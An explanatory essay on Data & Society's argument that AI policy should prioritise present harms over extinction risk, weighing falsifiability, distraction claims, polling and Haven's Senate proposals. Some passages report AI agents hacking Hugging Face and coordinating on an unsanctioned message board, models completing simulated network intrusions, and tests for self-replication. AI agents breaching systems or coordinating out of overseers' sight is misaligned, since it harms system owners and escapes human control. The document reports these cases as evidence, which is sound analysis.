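# Data & Society on existential risk and "AI safety"

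## Data & Society and the 2023 dispute over extinction risk

Data & Society is an independent nonprofit research institute in New York that studies how data, automation and artificial intelligence affect people's lives. Since 2023 its leaders and some of its researchers have argued that AI policy should start from harms already happening to workers, civil rights and marginalised communities, rather than from the possibility of human extinction. They took this position during a public dispute between two groups that both wanted stricter control of AI but disagreed, often bitterly, about why.

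### The institute

The technology scholar danah boyd, who spells her name in lower case, founded the institute in 2013 with a gift from Microsoft, where she had worked as a researcher since 2009. She led its board until 2022 and now advises it, according to Data & Society's profile *danah boyd*. Janet Haven joined in 2016, after 14 years at the Open Society Foundations, and Data & Society named her executive director in September 2017. From 2022 to 2025 she sat on the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, which advises the US executive branch.

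Data & Society depends on charitable gifts. Its *Funder List* includes the Ford, MacArthur, Knight, Hewlett and Open Society foundations, the Omidyar Network and the US National Science Foundation. Hewlett gave $600,000 over three years from July 2023. The institute says in its *Statement on Organizational Independence and Gift Acceptance* (2023) that Microsoft's final grant was in 2017 and that it turns down donors whose conduct conflicts with its values. Funding matters here because people on each side of the dispute accuse the other side of serving its funders. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of research on the dangers of advanced AI, does not appear on the institute's list for 2013 to 2024. Some industry money remains, since the 2024 entries include the Notre Dame-IBM Tech Ethics Lab.

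Much of the institute's research is about work. Its Labor Futures programme studies workplace surveillance and algorithmic management, the use of software to direct and monitor employees. Haven told ACM (2023), the professional society for computing, that the general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board had cited this research as foundational when calling for stronger protection of workers in a November 2022 memo. Other staff work on algorithmic accountability and have published a toolkit for algorithmic impact assessments, structured reviews of whom a system may harm, made before and during its use.

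Both lines of work take what the institute calls a sociotechnical approach. Researchers study a technology together with the people, institutions and incentives around it, and never assume that its technical properties alone will predict its effects. People trained this way would understandably be wary of extinction scenarios, which start from the properties of systems that nobody has built yet and that researchers can't observe in a workplace or benefits office.

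Data & Society does not claim to be a neutral observer of the industry. In its *2025 Annual Report* (2026), staff describe their goal as "shifting power" from technology companies to communities, movements and institutions that see ungoverned technology as a threat.

### The terms of the dispute

In this debate, existential risk means the risk that AI causes human extinction or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Alignment means making an AI system behave as its developers, or people more broadly, intend. The usual extinction scenario is a failure of alignment in which a system more capable than any human pursues a goal that nobody meant to give it, and people cannot stop it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical system with general cognitive abilities, and a superintelligence is one that exceeds humans in most domains.

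"AI safety" literally means work to prevent serious harm from AI, but in this dispute it often refers to the community concerned with extinction risk from advanced AI. AI ethics is work on fairness, accountability, labour and rights in AI systems already in use.

The names "AI safety" and "AI ethics" don't clearly separate the two groups' concerns. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) point out in *Views on AI aren't binary* that biased policing software is a safety matter for the people it affects, and that protecting future generations is an ethical question. The two groups also use "existential" differently, because people in AI ethics also apply it to threats to the existence of a particular person or community.

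### An open letter and a single sentence

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Outside experts and the laboratories would use the time to write shared safety protocols. The letter raised concerns about propaganda and lost jobs as well as nonhuman minds that might replace humanity, and it called for new regulators, audits, watermarking and liability for harm. It eventually drew 31,810 signatures, including Elon Musk's.

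Some of the sharpest objections came from researchers whose work the letter cited. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell had written "Stochastic Parrots", a well-known 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarking, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut objected on different grounds in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. She had argued that AI could already worsen decisions about nuclear war and climate change without reaching human-level intelligence. Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, replied that people should take both short-term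 and long-term risks seriously.

Data & Society responded on 3 April 2023 with *AI Harms Are Already Here*, which rejected more self-regulation by industry and called for government rules grounded in rights. This directly answered the letter's request for a voluntary pause, but was less of an answer to the rest of the letter, whose signatories had also asked for regulators with real powers. The two sides were closer on policy than their tone suggested, and disagreed largely over which dangers the rules should focus on.

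The second document left much less room for agreement. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released a 22-word statement that called reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

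The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement no longer mentioned jobs, misinformation or liability. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) did add that the harms people already feel need attention, but few readers of the statement go on to the press release. To critics, the signatures of company chiefs made the statement look like an industry document.

Gebru and Alondra Nelson, a former White House adviser, backed a counter-statement the same year, but not all the critics rejected concern about the future. VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement* quotes Nelson endorsing the view that present harms and "uncertain hazards and risks on the horizon" both call for urgent attention.

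### What each camp holds against the other

Bristow and colleagues set out both camps' grievances as stereotypes, which they later argue against. In this account, people in the ethics camp doubt that uncontrollable AI is near or even possible. They object that the safety camp has not explained how AI would end humanity and gives probabilities for it without evidence. They see the safety camp as a narrow group, mostly highly educated white men from fairly affluent backgrounds, who are unlikely to suffer from AI until everybody else has.

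Some trace the whole programme to an ideology rooted in effective altruism, a movement to do the most good with the resources available, and longtermism, which Bristow and colleagues loosely define as giving people in the far future the same moral weight as people now. There is also resentment over money and careers, because companies penalised some researchers for raising concerns about algorithmic harms, and several of those companies now invest in alignment work or at least praise it.

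The safety camp's main complaint is that critics dismiss catastrophe with words like "alarmism" instead of arguments. Its members argue that AI capabilities are growing unpredictably and that nobody has a method for ensuring that a powerful system's goals fit human ones. If so, fixing only today's systems could do little to prevent a catastrophe. They also object to answering for an ideology, because whether AI could cause a catastrophe does not depend on what else the people warning of it believe.

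Bristow and colleagues think much of this hostility is avoidable, and they point out that both camps want regulation and impact assessments and doubt that companies take responsibility seriously. They also concede to the ethics camp that talk of extinction benefits AI companies, because it makes their products sound powerful and draws lawmakers' attention away from issues such as copyright and surveillance.

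The remaining disagreement is mainly about probability. Most people in the safety camp expect that developers will eventually be able to build agents that no one can control, while most in the ethics camp consider the chance of this negligible or zero for the foreseeable future. The answer affects many decisions, including how to divide funding and which regulations are proportionate. The two camps also differ in values, so people who agreed on the odds of catastrophe could still disagree about priorities. Safety researchers tend to focus on the greatest number of people, including future generations, whereas ethics researchers give priority to those who already carry the heaviest burdens.

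The paper catalogues complaints but is not a survey, so it doesn't show how common each one is. Its authors withheld some references because they considered the topic so sensitive.

Dividing the debate into two camps also leaves out the people who want AI built faster. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared three positions, using one text for each. For existential risk they chose *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose staff expect superintelligence to wipe out humanity unless governments halt its development. For acceleration they chose the investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, and for critical scholarship the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded. They examined each text for its picture of the future, its social values, the role it gives technology and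 how much it leaves to human choice.

Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three positions are deterministic. MIRI foresees extinction without a global halt, Andreessen sees free markets and technology as the only way to prosper, and DAIR expects AI to entrench inequality unless communities resist. The charge seems overstated for MIRI and DAIR, since warning that things will go badly unless people act presumes that they can. The paper also uses only one text per position, which is little evidence. The comparison is more useful on who should decide. MIRI looks to governments acting together, Andreessen to entrepreneurs, and DAIR to the communities that bear the consequences. Data & Society's stated goals put it close to DAIR.

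### Where other organisations stand

DAIR's researchers are among the firmest critics of the idea that AI could cause human extinction. Alex Hanna, its director of research, and Emily Bender wrote *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* for Scientific American, which printed it in early 2024. They listed wrongful arrests, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft through management software, and urged regulators to ignore "imaginary scenarios". They also wrote that language models cannot reason, a claim that later models have made outdated. Their confidence that machines could not go rogue rested partly on that claim, but the harms they listed do not depend on it.

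The AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation critical of the large technology companies, argued in 2025 that warnings of extinction serve the industry's interests in the same way as sales talk about AGI. In its view, both present AI as all-powerful, attract investment and feed the idea of an arms race with China. This is plausible as an account of rhetoric, but it is harder to say how much the warnings added to investment, since companies had ample commercial reasons to build large models anyway.

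AlgorithmWatch, a European research and advocacy organisation, takes a middle position. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp take long-term risks seriously but reject AGI as the sole focus. They criticise a calculation in which even a 1% chance of extinction, multiplied by a practically endless line of future generations, outweighs any harm to people alive today, including human rights violations. They add that the 1% is a personal judgement, not an observed frequency. They conclude that as long as longtermists reason this way, the two perspectives will stay at odds, because one "is designed to override the other".

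That objection does not apply to everyone who fears extinction. Brauner and Chan, two doctoral researchers who helped draft the May statement and gather its signatures, made their case in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023) without appealing to distant generations. They warned of dangers that might arrive within 20 years and argued that present harms and extinction risk have common causes.

One root is that developers do not know how to make systems behave reliably as intended. Their example is a health-care algorithm that used past spending as a stand-in for medical need, and so discriminated against Black patients, on whom hospitals had historically spent less. The other root is competitive pressure combined with weak accountability. They therefore proposed remedies meant to serve both causes: public oversight of computing power and data, independent audits, human control of critical decisions,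 and more money for safety and social research.

The argument fits some harms better than others. The health-care algorithm did something its designers had not wanted. But software that monitors warehouse staff minute by minute may do exactly what its buyer wants, and aligning it better with the buyer would not help the staff. Only the accountability half of the argument applies to harms of that kind, which are the core of Data & Society's labour research.

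### The institute's voices in the debate

Haven has addressed extinction risk most often as executive director, including in a statement to the US Senate. She wrote an op-ed on the pause letter with Jenna Burrell, a sociologist who was then the institute's director of research. Burrell, now an affiliate, also wrote her own essay on the subject. Data & Society appointed Alice Marwick director of research in September 2024 (Data & Society, 2024). Brian J. Chen, a former staff attorney at the National Employment Law Project, has been policy director since February 2023. Serena Oduro, the policy manager, leads the institute's work with US states. She previously served as senior policy analyst and managed Data & Society's involvement in the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body announced in November 2023.

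## The argument against letting extinction risk set policy

A week after the one-sentence statement on extinction came out, Jenna Burrell (2023) responded with *Artificial Intelligence and the Ever-Receding Horizon of the Future*, published in the online magazine Tech Policy Press. She drew on a 2010 argument by Paul Dourish and Genevieve Bell about sensors and networked gadgets. Dourish and Bell argued that technologists' habit of focusing on a "proximate future" that seems about to arrive distracts people from the present and excuses technologists from responsibility for it. Burrell thought warnings of extinction had the same effect as the old promises of convenience, even though the future they describe is bleak.

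Six months later, on 6 December 2023, Janet Haven took the case to a Senate AI Insight Forum whose title included the words "Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". In *Written Statement of Janet Haven* (2023), she told the senators that AI policy should rest on evidence of current harm to people. She wrote as executive director, so her statement is closer to an institutional position than Burrell's essay.

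Between them the two texts make five claims:

- Nobody can falsify an extinction scenario (both authors).
- There is no evidence on AI comparable to the evidence on nuclear weapons (Haven).
- Extinction scenarios draw attention away from present harms (both).
- They serve the firms whose leaders voice them (Burrell).
- The public wants lawmakers to deal with present harms (Haven).

Haven writes that "the possibility of a doomsday scenario is important to take into account", and places it on a spectrum with other risks from advanced technology, but she objects to policy that focuses on it "exclusively, or even primarily". This claim about priorities is easier to defend than a flat denial of the risk, but it also leaves less to argue about. Even the signatories of the May statement had asked for extinction risk to be only one priority among several, and hardly anyone wanted Congress to work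 on nothing else. Burrell's essay does not concede, as Haven does, that the risk is important to consider, and it calls the statement "alarmism".

### Can anyone test an extinction scenario?

"Something not-quite-yet realized cannot be disproven," Burrell wrote. Haven cited the essay and went further, calling hypothetical AI threats unprovable and unfalsifiable "by definition".

This argument has some merit, because the bare claim that AI might one day cause extinction has no deadline, so an uneventful year doesn't count against it. But the same is true of any undated warning, such as one about a pandemic worse than any so far, and governments still prepare for pandemics. They do so by judging the likelihood of the steps that would lead to one.

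Burrell's own examples also weaken her argument. She cites Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Elon Musk's statements that self-driving cars would soon replace human drivers, and invites readers to compare both with reality. Readers can make that comparison only because predictions about AI can fail. Hinton said in 2016 that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten, and at the end of 2026 hospitals still employ radiologists. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities, although people still drive the great majority of cars. Musk was badly wrong about the date, but anyone who concluded in 2023 that the technology would never arrive would also have been wrong. Both cases are good reasons to discount confident timetables, but they are weak evidence about whether a capability will eventually arrive.

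A warning with a date isn't always testable. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned that rogue agents might take over the entire internet, possibly within six months, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Amodei gave an earliest date but no latest one, so he would not have to concede that he was wrong if this hasn't happened by March 2027. Burrell's objection still applies to warnings phrased like this.

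It fits measured capabilities much less well. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body, estimates the length, in human working time, of the longest cybersecurity tasks that AI models can reliably complete. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded its earlier projections, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

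Tests can also show that a model lacks a dangerous capability. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a security evaluation of an OpenAI model, success on "Hard" challenges rose from 17% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% for Astra, but neither model solved any "Elite" challenges. OpenAI has also defined a "Critical" cyber capability. One criterion, which a model can plainly fail to meet, is finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help.

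Such tests cover the steps towards a catastrophe. The AI Security Institute (AISI) even tests for precursors of losing control, including a simplified form of self-replication, in which a model copies itself onto other computers, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. No experiment could cover the last step, in which a system that has escaped control goes on to kill everyone. The falsifiability objection therefore applies to the last step but not to many of the earlier ones. Haven accepts part of this later in her statement, where she credits tests of whether AI could design new poisons and bioweapons with showing how a model "might present an existential threat to safety". If tests can show that, the threat is not by definition unfalsifiable.

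### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Haven argues that politicians who tried to avert a nuclear apocalypse in the last century had clear evidence of what nuclear weapons do to people, societies and the planet. She sees no equivalent evidence that the existential threat from AI deserves lawmakers' "undivided attention".

She is right that AI has caused no disaster like Hiroshima. But Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed only what one bomb does to a city. Nobody has seen a full nuclear exchange, so the fear of one rests on extrapolation from smaller events, and people worried about AI reason the same way. The evidence on nuclear weapons also came from using them on people, and a government that waited for equivalent evidence about AI would have to let the first disaster happen.

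In 2023, though, there was little to extrapolate from. Haven named two scenarios that she considered thought experiments: a superintelligence that humans cannot control, and "a hyper-powerful machine that finds and attacks vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure". Three years later, researchers can measure a good part of the infrastructure scenario.

The AI Security Institute builds simulated computer networks, known as cyber ranges, and tests whether AI models can break into them. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The attack would take a person an estimated 20 hours. The network was small and weakly defended, so the institute built harder ones.

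Zero Energy is the hardest so far, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models in its title broke through in every completed run without human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra made 12 attempts. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

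The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Zero Energy is also an enterprise network, not a power grid, according to the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The institute's simulation of an industrial control system is closer to what Haven described. A later version of Mythos Preview broke into it in 3 of 10 tries, according to the news report *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

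Some of this has happened outside simulations. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent evaluation group METR, covers a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate the attack.

Machines that can find and attack weaknesses in networks therefore now exist. Haven's remark about the lack of empirical evidence was fair when she wrote it, but it is out of date for this scenario. Such attacks are still very far from causing extinction. The range results show what a model can do when researchers tell it to attack. They do not show whether it would try to keep control against people's wishes, or whether it would succeed against defenders who were fighting back. The Hugging Face break-in is more worrying on the question of control,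 because the agents organised themselves in a way their developer had not approved. But neither case shows how compromised computers would lead to everyone's death. Someone who thought extinction very unlikely in 2023 has reason to raise that estimate, but could still reasonably think that extinction risk should not come first in policy.

Haven treats this scenario as speculation when she argues about priorities, but later in the statement, when she argues for her proposals, she treats it as a real threat. The later view has held up better. There she lists "the risk of AI hijacking critical infrastructure systems" among the novel threats that testing and human oversight could help to catch.

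### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Haven warned that doomsday scenarios "should not distract Congress", and Burrell said the May statement "seems intent on drowning out other priorities". Neither offered evidence that talk of extinction risk was drawing attention away from other issues.

The best experimental evidence comes from two political scientists at the University of Zurich. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi 2025) reports three online survey experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 participants in total. The samples were 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group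 read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later studies, they also rated how likely the outcomes were and how large their impact would be.

Reading about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. It did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms. In February it raised their ratings of AI's capacity to cause such harms by 0.18 points, but the June effect was smaller and not statistically significant after correcting for multiple hypothesis tests.

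One result did point towards distraction. In May, people who had read the catastrophe headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed significance after the correction. The larger June study found no such drop. The June participants also rated immediate harms as clearly more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had seen.

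This is decent evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make ordinary people care less about bias or lost jobs. It's much weaker evidence about Congress, because participants could rate every danger as highly as they liked, whereas committees have limited time for hearings and foundations have limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, makes the same distinction, treating the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaving open the effect on institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

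The evidence on institutions is patchier. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) conclude that the distraction claim is largely unsupported. They point out that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job displacement. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk from the largest models. They also cite search data showing steady or growing interest in AI ethics, and continued funding for organisations in the field. Uuk is not a neutral judge, because he works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, but anyone can check these examples.

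Funding in 2023 is evidence against the claim that concern about extinction draws attention and money away from AI's current harms. The Algorithmic Justice League, AI for the People and DAIR all received major grants that year from the Ford or MacArthur foundations, and on 1 November ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on current harms. The UK's AI Safety Summit, held the same month, supports the claim. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to extinction, while the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. The organisers justified this by saying that other international processes were already dealing with present harms.

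This evidence doesn't isolate the effect of extinction warnings, because interest in all AI topics grew after ChatGPT appeared. Funding for work on present harms might have grown even faster without the warnings. Swoboda and colleagues concede some trade-offs. For instance, removing biased material from training data might do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a philosophical essay responding to similar arguments in the journal *Nature*, asks why people shouldn't care about short-term and long-term risks together, and about how they are connected. That is easy to agree with, but it doesn't help much in deciding how to divide a budget. Attention to extinction risk could plausibly distract from short-term risks at a particular summit or in a particular budget, but nobody has shown that it generally does.

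### Who gains from the warnings

Burrell drew attention to the signature of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on the May statement. Altman had recently suggested that planned European regulation might force his company to leave Europe. Burrell described those rules as dealing with copyright, privacy and police use of AI, which are all present-day issues. She inferred that AI firms find a speculative future easier to face than rules like these. The timing fits, but she had no direct evidence of Altman's motive and wrote only that it was "perhaps not a coincidence".

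The same argument returned on a larger scale on September 12, 2026, when Amodei published an essay arguing that companies need to pace the development of AI models. Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed it within nine hours. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety before growth might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown whose terms it had not chosen.

Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, was harsher. She called talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way" to avoid addressing known harms, and noted that the warnings came just as opposition was growing to data centres and to AI in classrooms. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Otherwise, he said, the appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning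 an attempt by established firms to shape the rules in their favour.

Lennard and Sacks suspect the same people of self-interest but draw nearly opposite lessons, so this suspicion is evidently compatible with almost any policy. Lennard wants action on the damage AI already does, while Sacks worries that slowing down would let China catch up.

It also doesn't settle whether the warnings are true. Insurers profit from fear of floods, but floods still happen. Motive does matter when listeners have to rely on testimony, as most senators do with AI. Altman's signature should then count for little, and Hinton's for more, since he left Google largely so that he could criticise the industry freely. A warning also deserves more weight when the speaker sacrifices something by giving it. Altman said in September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do, which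 is at least a visible sacrifice, although companies postpone share sales for many reasons.

Swoboda and colleagues add that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products. They think exaggerating the dangers of AI would be a risky strategy for AI companies, because frightened voters and politicians are likely to demand more regulation. This is a good reply to the idea that the warnings are a ploy to escape regulation altogether, but it works less well against the suspicion that the companies want to write the rules themselves.

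Lennard avoids most of these difficulties by setting aside what the executives believe. She argues that talk of extinction risk is convenient for them whether or not they mean it. But her argument then depends on whether this talk displaces action on present harms, and the evidence that it does is thin.

### What the public wants

Haven told the senators that dealing with material harms "is what the American people want". She cited polls from November 2023 on worries about hiring, health care and privacy, and asked lawmakers to respond to these concerns "rather than to unverifiable risks". Two later surveys seem at first to contradict each other on whether she was right.

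Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested which messages about AI would move people to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans messages from a pool of 18, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, people picked the most and least compelling of four messages, so nobody could rate everything as urgent. Messages about jobs came first, and messages about children also did well. Existential risk came last, behind weapons of mass destruction, inequality and mental health. The researchers believe that AI could cause extinction and want the public to demand action, so they are unlikely to have wanted this result.

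Eleven months later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were "very" (38%) or "somewhat" (35%) concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, reports that the exact question was "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" He interprets the answers to mean that most Americans believe the risk exists. That may be slightly too strong, since it is easy to agree that AI "could potentially" threaten survival, and "somewhat concerned" may mean only mild worry. Roser also warns that wording can shift results substantially.

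The two surveys are compatible because Quinnipiac asked whether people worry about a danger, while the message test measured which danger would get them to act. Many people can fear extinction and still be more likely to write to Congress about jobs. Some people may also have changed their minds between the surveys, since the Quinnipiac poll followed weeks of news about rogue agents and the appeals to slow down.

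Haven's ranking of public concerns still mostly holds. When asked to choose, 52% of the Quinnipiac University Poll's respondents were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous agents. But the poll doesn't support her contrast between what constituents want and what she called unverifiable risks, since 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. If voters' concerns were a reason for Congress to act on hiring software in 2023, the 73% are a reason for it to take extinction seriously now. Their worry isn't evidence that the danger is real, but it didn't come from trust in the industry either, since 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

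## Present harms first, as preparation for later risks

Most of Haven's statement to the Senate sets out what Congress should do. Haven wanted laws against the harms AI already causes, both because people are suffering from them and because such laws would create the means to catch new dangers as they appear. The second reason matters most to the dispute, because even someone who worries mainly about extinction could accept it.

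### The harms Haven puts first

She listed five areas: workers' jobs and opportunities, heavy use of water and energy, racially biased medical treatment, arbitrary decisions about social and medical benefits, and civil rights abuses in policing and the courts. The evidence behind the list ranges from large statistical studies to newspaper reports of single cases.

The best-known study is *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues (2019). It examined the health-care algorithm that Brauner and Chan also used as an example, a commercial program that chose patients for extra care. The study compared the risk scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large academic hospital with how ill they actually were. At the score that led to automatic enrolment, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients.

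The software predicted what patients would cost, without using race. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. If equally sick patients had received equal scores, the Black share of those enrolled automatically would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers then worked with the manufacturer to change what the software predicted, which cut the bias by 84%. The fix was technical, but only outsiders with access to the data noticed the problem.

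Haven also cited a newer study, *Large language models propagate race-based medicine* (2023), in which Omiye and colleagues asked four chatbot models nine questions, five times each. Every model sometimes repeated discredited beliefs about racial differences. Those models are long out of date, so the result doesn't indicate current error rates. But it shows a familiar harm recurring in a very different kind of system, which gives some support to Haven's view that rules should outlast particular technologies.

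On policing, she pointed to a 2023 New York Times report on a false arrest in Detroit. The newspaper reported six known cases in which police had wrongly accused someone after a facial recognition match, and all six people were Black. These cases don't establish an error rate. In 2024, Detroit police agreed not to arrest anyone based on a match alone.

The water figures have held up less well. *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* (2023), which Haven cited, estimated that ChatGPT used half a litre of water for 20 to 50 questions. Google estimated in 2025 that a typical text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.26 millilitres, although this excludes water used by power plants. Total demand is a better reason for concern than the amount used per question.

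### The institute's research on work and data centres

Data & Society's own evidence is strongest on work. *The Constant Boss* (Nguyen, 2021), which draws on conversations with workers, unions and privacy specialists, describes monitoring that speeds up work, makes jobs less secure and worsens racial profiling. Such research can explain how the harm happens but not how common it is. *Challenging Worker Datafication* (Mateescu, 2023), which Haven cited, reviews possible remedies, from bans on collecting some data to union bargaining over its use.

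Safeguards against present harms may not carry over to later ones. Longiaru, Negrón and colleagues (2025), in *The “Privacy” Trap*, an October 2025 brief, describe techniques that let employers analyse a workforce and make predictions about it without accessing anyone's personal data. An employer can therefore obey privacy law and still control workers in the ways that first caused concern. According to UC Law San Francisco's *Do ‘Privacy-Preserving’ Technologies Harm Workers?* (2025), the brief recommends focusing regulation on outcomes and workers' rights instead of on each new technology. This seems right, but it means that a rule written for a present harm will protect people later only if it targets the harm rather than the method used to cause it.

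The institute's 2025 work on data centres focuses mostly on local effects. In *Data Centers Aren’t the Future of American Prosperity*, Kneese and Woluchem (2025) report that a finished data centre usually employs fewer than 100 people, and that tax breaks cost at least ten states more than $100 million. They also cite a finding that West Virginia's electricity customers face a bill of over $440 million for two proposed transmission lines serving data centres in Virginia. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thinks most objections to data centres "collapse under scrutiny", but it blames the real problems mainly on subsidies and energy bottlenecks, so its view of subsidies is close to Data & Society's.

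Kneese and Woluchem expected the sector's global energy use to double by 2030. The International Energy Agency still projects roughly that, a rise from about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 1,000 in 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) and Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge* (2026).

Rules on tax breaks and power lines would do little to stop a model that nobody can control. Kneese and Strubell (2025), in *A Holistic Framework for Measuring and Reporting AI's Impacts*, propose something closer to a safeguard against both present harms and later risks. They want common standards for reporting energy and water consumption, which would also give a government some idea of how much computing each data center does.

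### How today's rules are supposed to catch new dangers

Haven's argument has five steps:

1. Congress turns accepted principles into legal duties. Systems must be safe and effective, must not discriminate, must protect data, must be transparent and must leave people a human to turn to.
2. Developers test systems before deployment, and someone carries out an algorithmic impact assessment.
3. Developers report what they find, including where their training data came from. Haven thought this could help keep instructions for chemical weapons out of a model.
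4. A human stays "in the loop", able to step in when something goes wrong.
5. If a system proves unsafe, ineffective or in breach of people's rights, nobody uses it.

She calls testing, impact assessments and human oversight "evergreen" across all AI harms. She wants a general capacity to look for trouble instead of a separate regime for each imagined disaster, because "we don't know what we don't know". She describes the option not to use AI as an "irreplaceable policy lever" for people worried about existential risk.

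### Why technical tests are not enough

The institute relies on its sociotechnical approach to decide what to test. In *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy* (2024), Chen and Metcalf trace the term "sociotechnical" to British researchers who studied a coal mine after the Second World War. New machinery should have raised output, but it broke up the small teams in which miners had worked and competed, and the resulting slowdowns wiped out the gains. The researchers concluded that the mine's owner had to treat the machines and the teams as one system.

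Chen and Metcalf suggest that policymakers ask what systems surround a technology, what problem it can actually solve, and who holds power over whom. They illustrate the first question with Sepsis Watch, a tool at Duke University Hospital that helps staff spot sepsis. Its designers had considered doctors' authority but not the nurses, who ended up doing most of the work of operating the tool and explaining its output. The tool worked partly because staff repaired the disruption it caused.

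Electronic monitoring of home care shows what happens without such repairs. In 2016, to reduce fraud and waste, Congress required home health aides paid through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, to use an app that tracks their location and activities. But much of an aide's work doesn't divide into tasks that an app can log. Workers found the system burdensome and felt watched, some even criminalised, and more accurate location tracking would not have solved these problems.

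Oduro and Kneese, in *AI Governance Needs Sociotechnical Expertise* (2024), apply the same reasoning to safety engineering. They cite two crashes of self-driving test vehicles that had suitable safety features, but whose human operators rarely used them or used them hesitantly. Likewise, a human in the loop may do little in Haven's fourth step. They also admit that general-purpose models are harder to assess than older systems, because nobody can list all their uses and users in advance.

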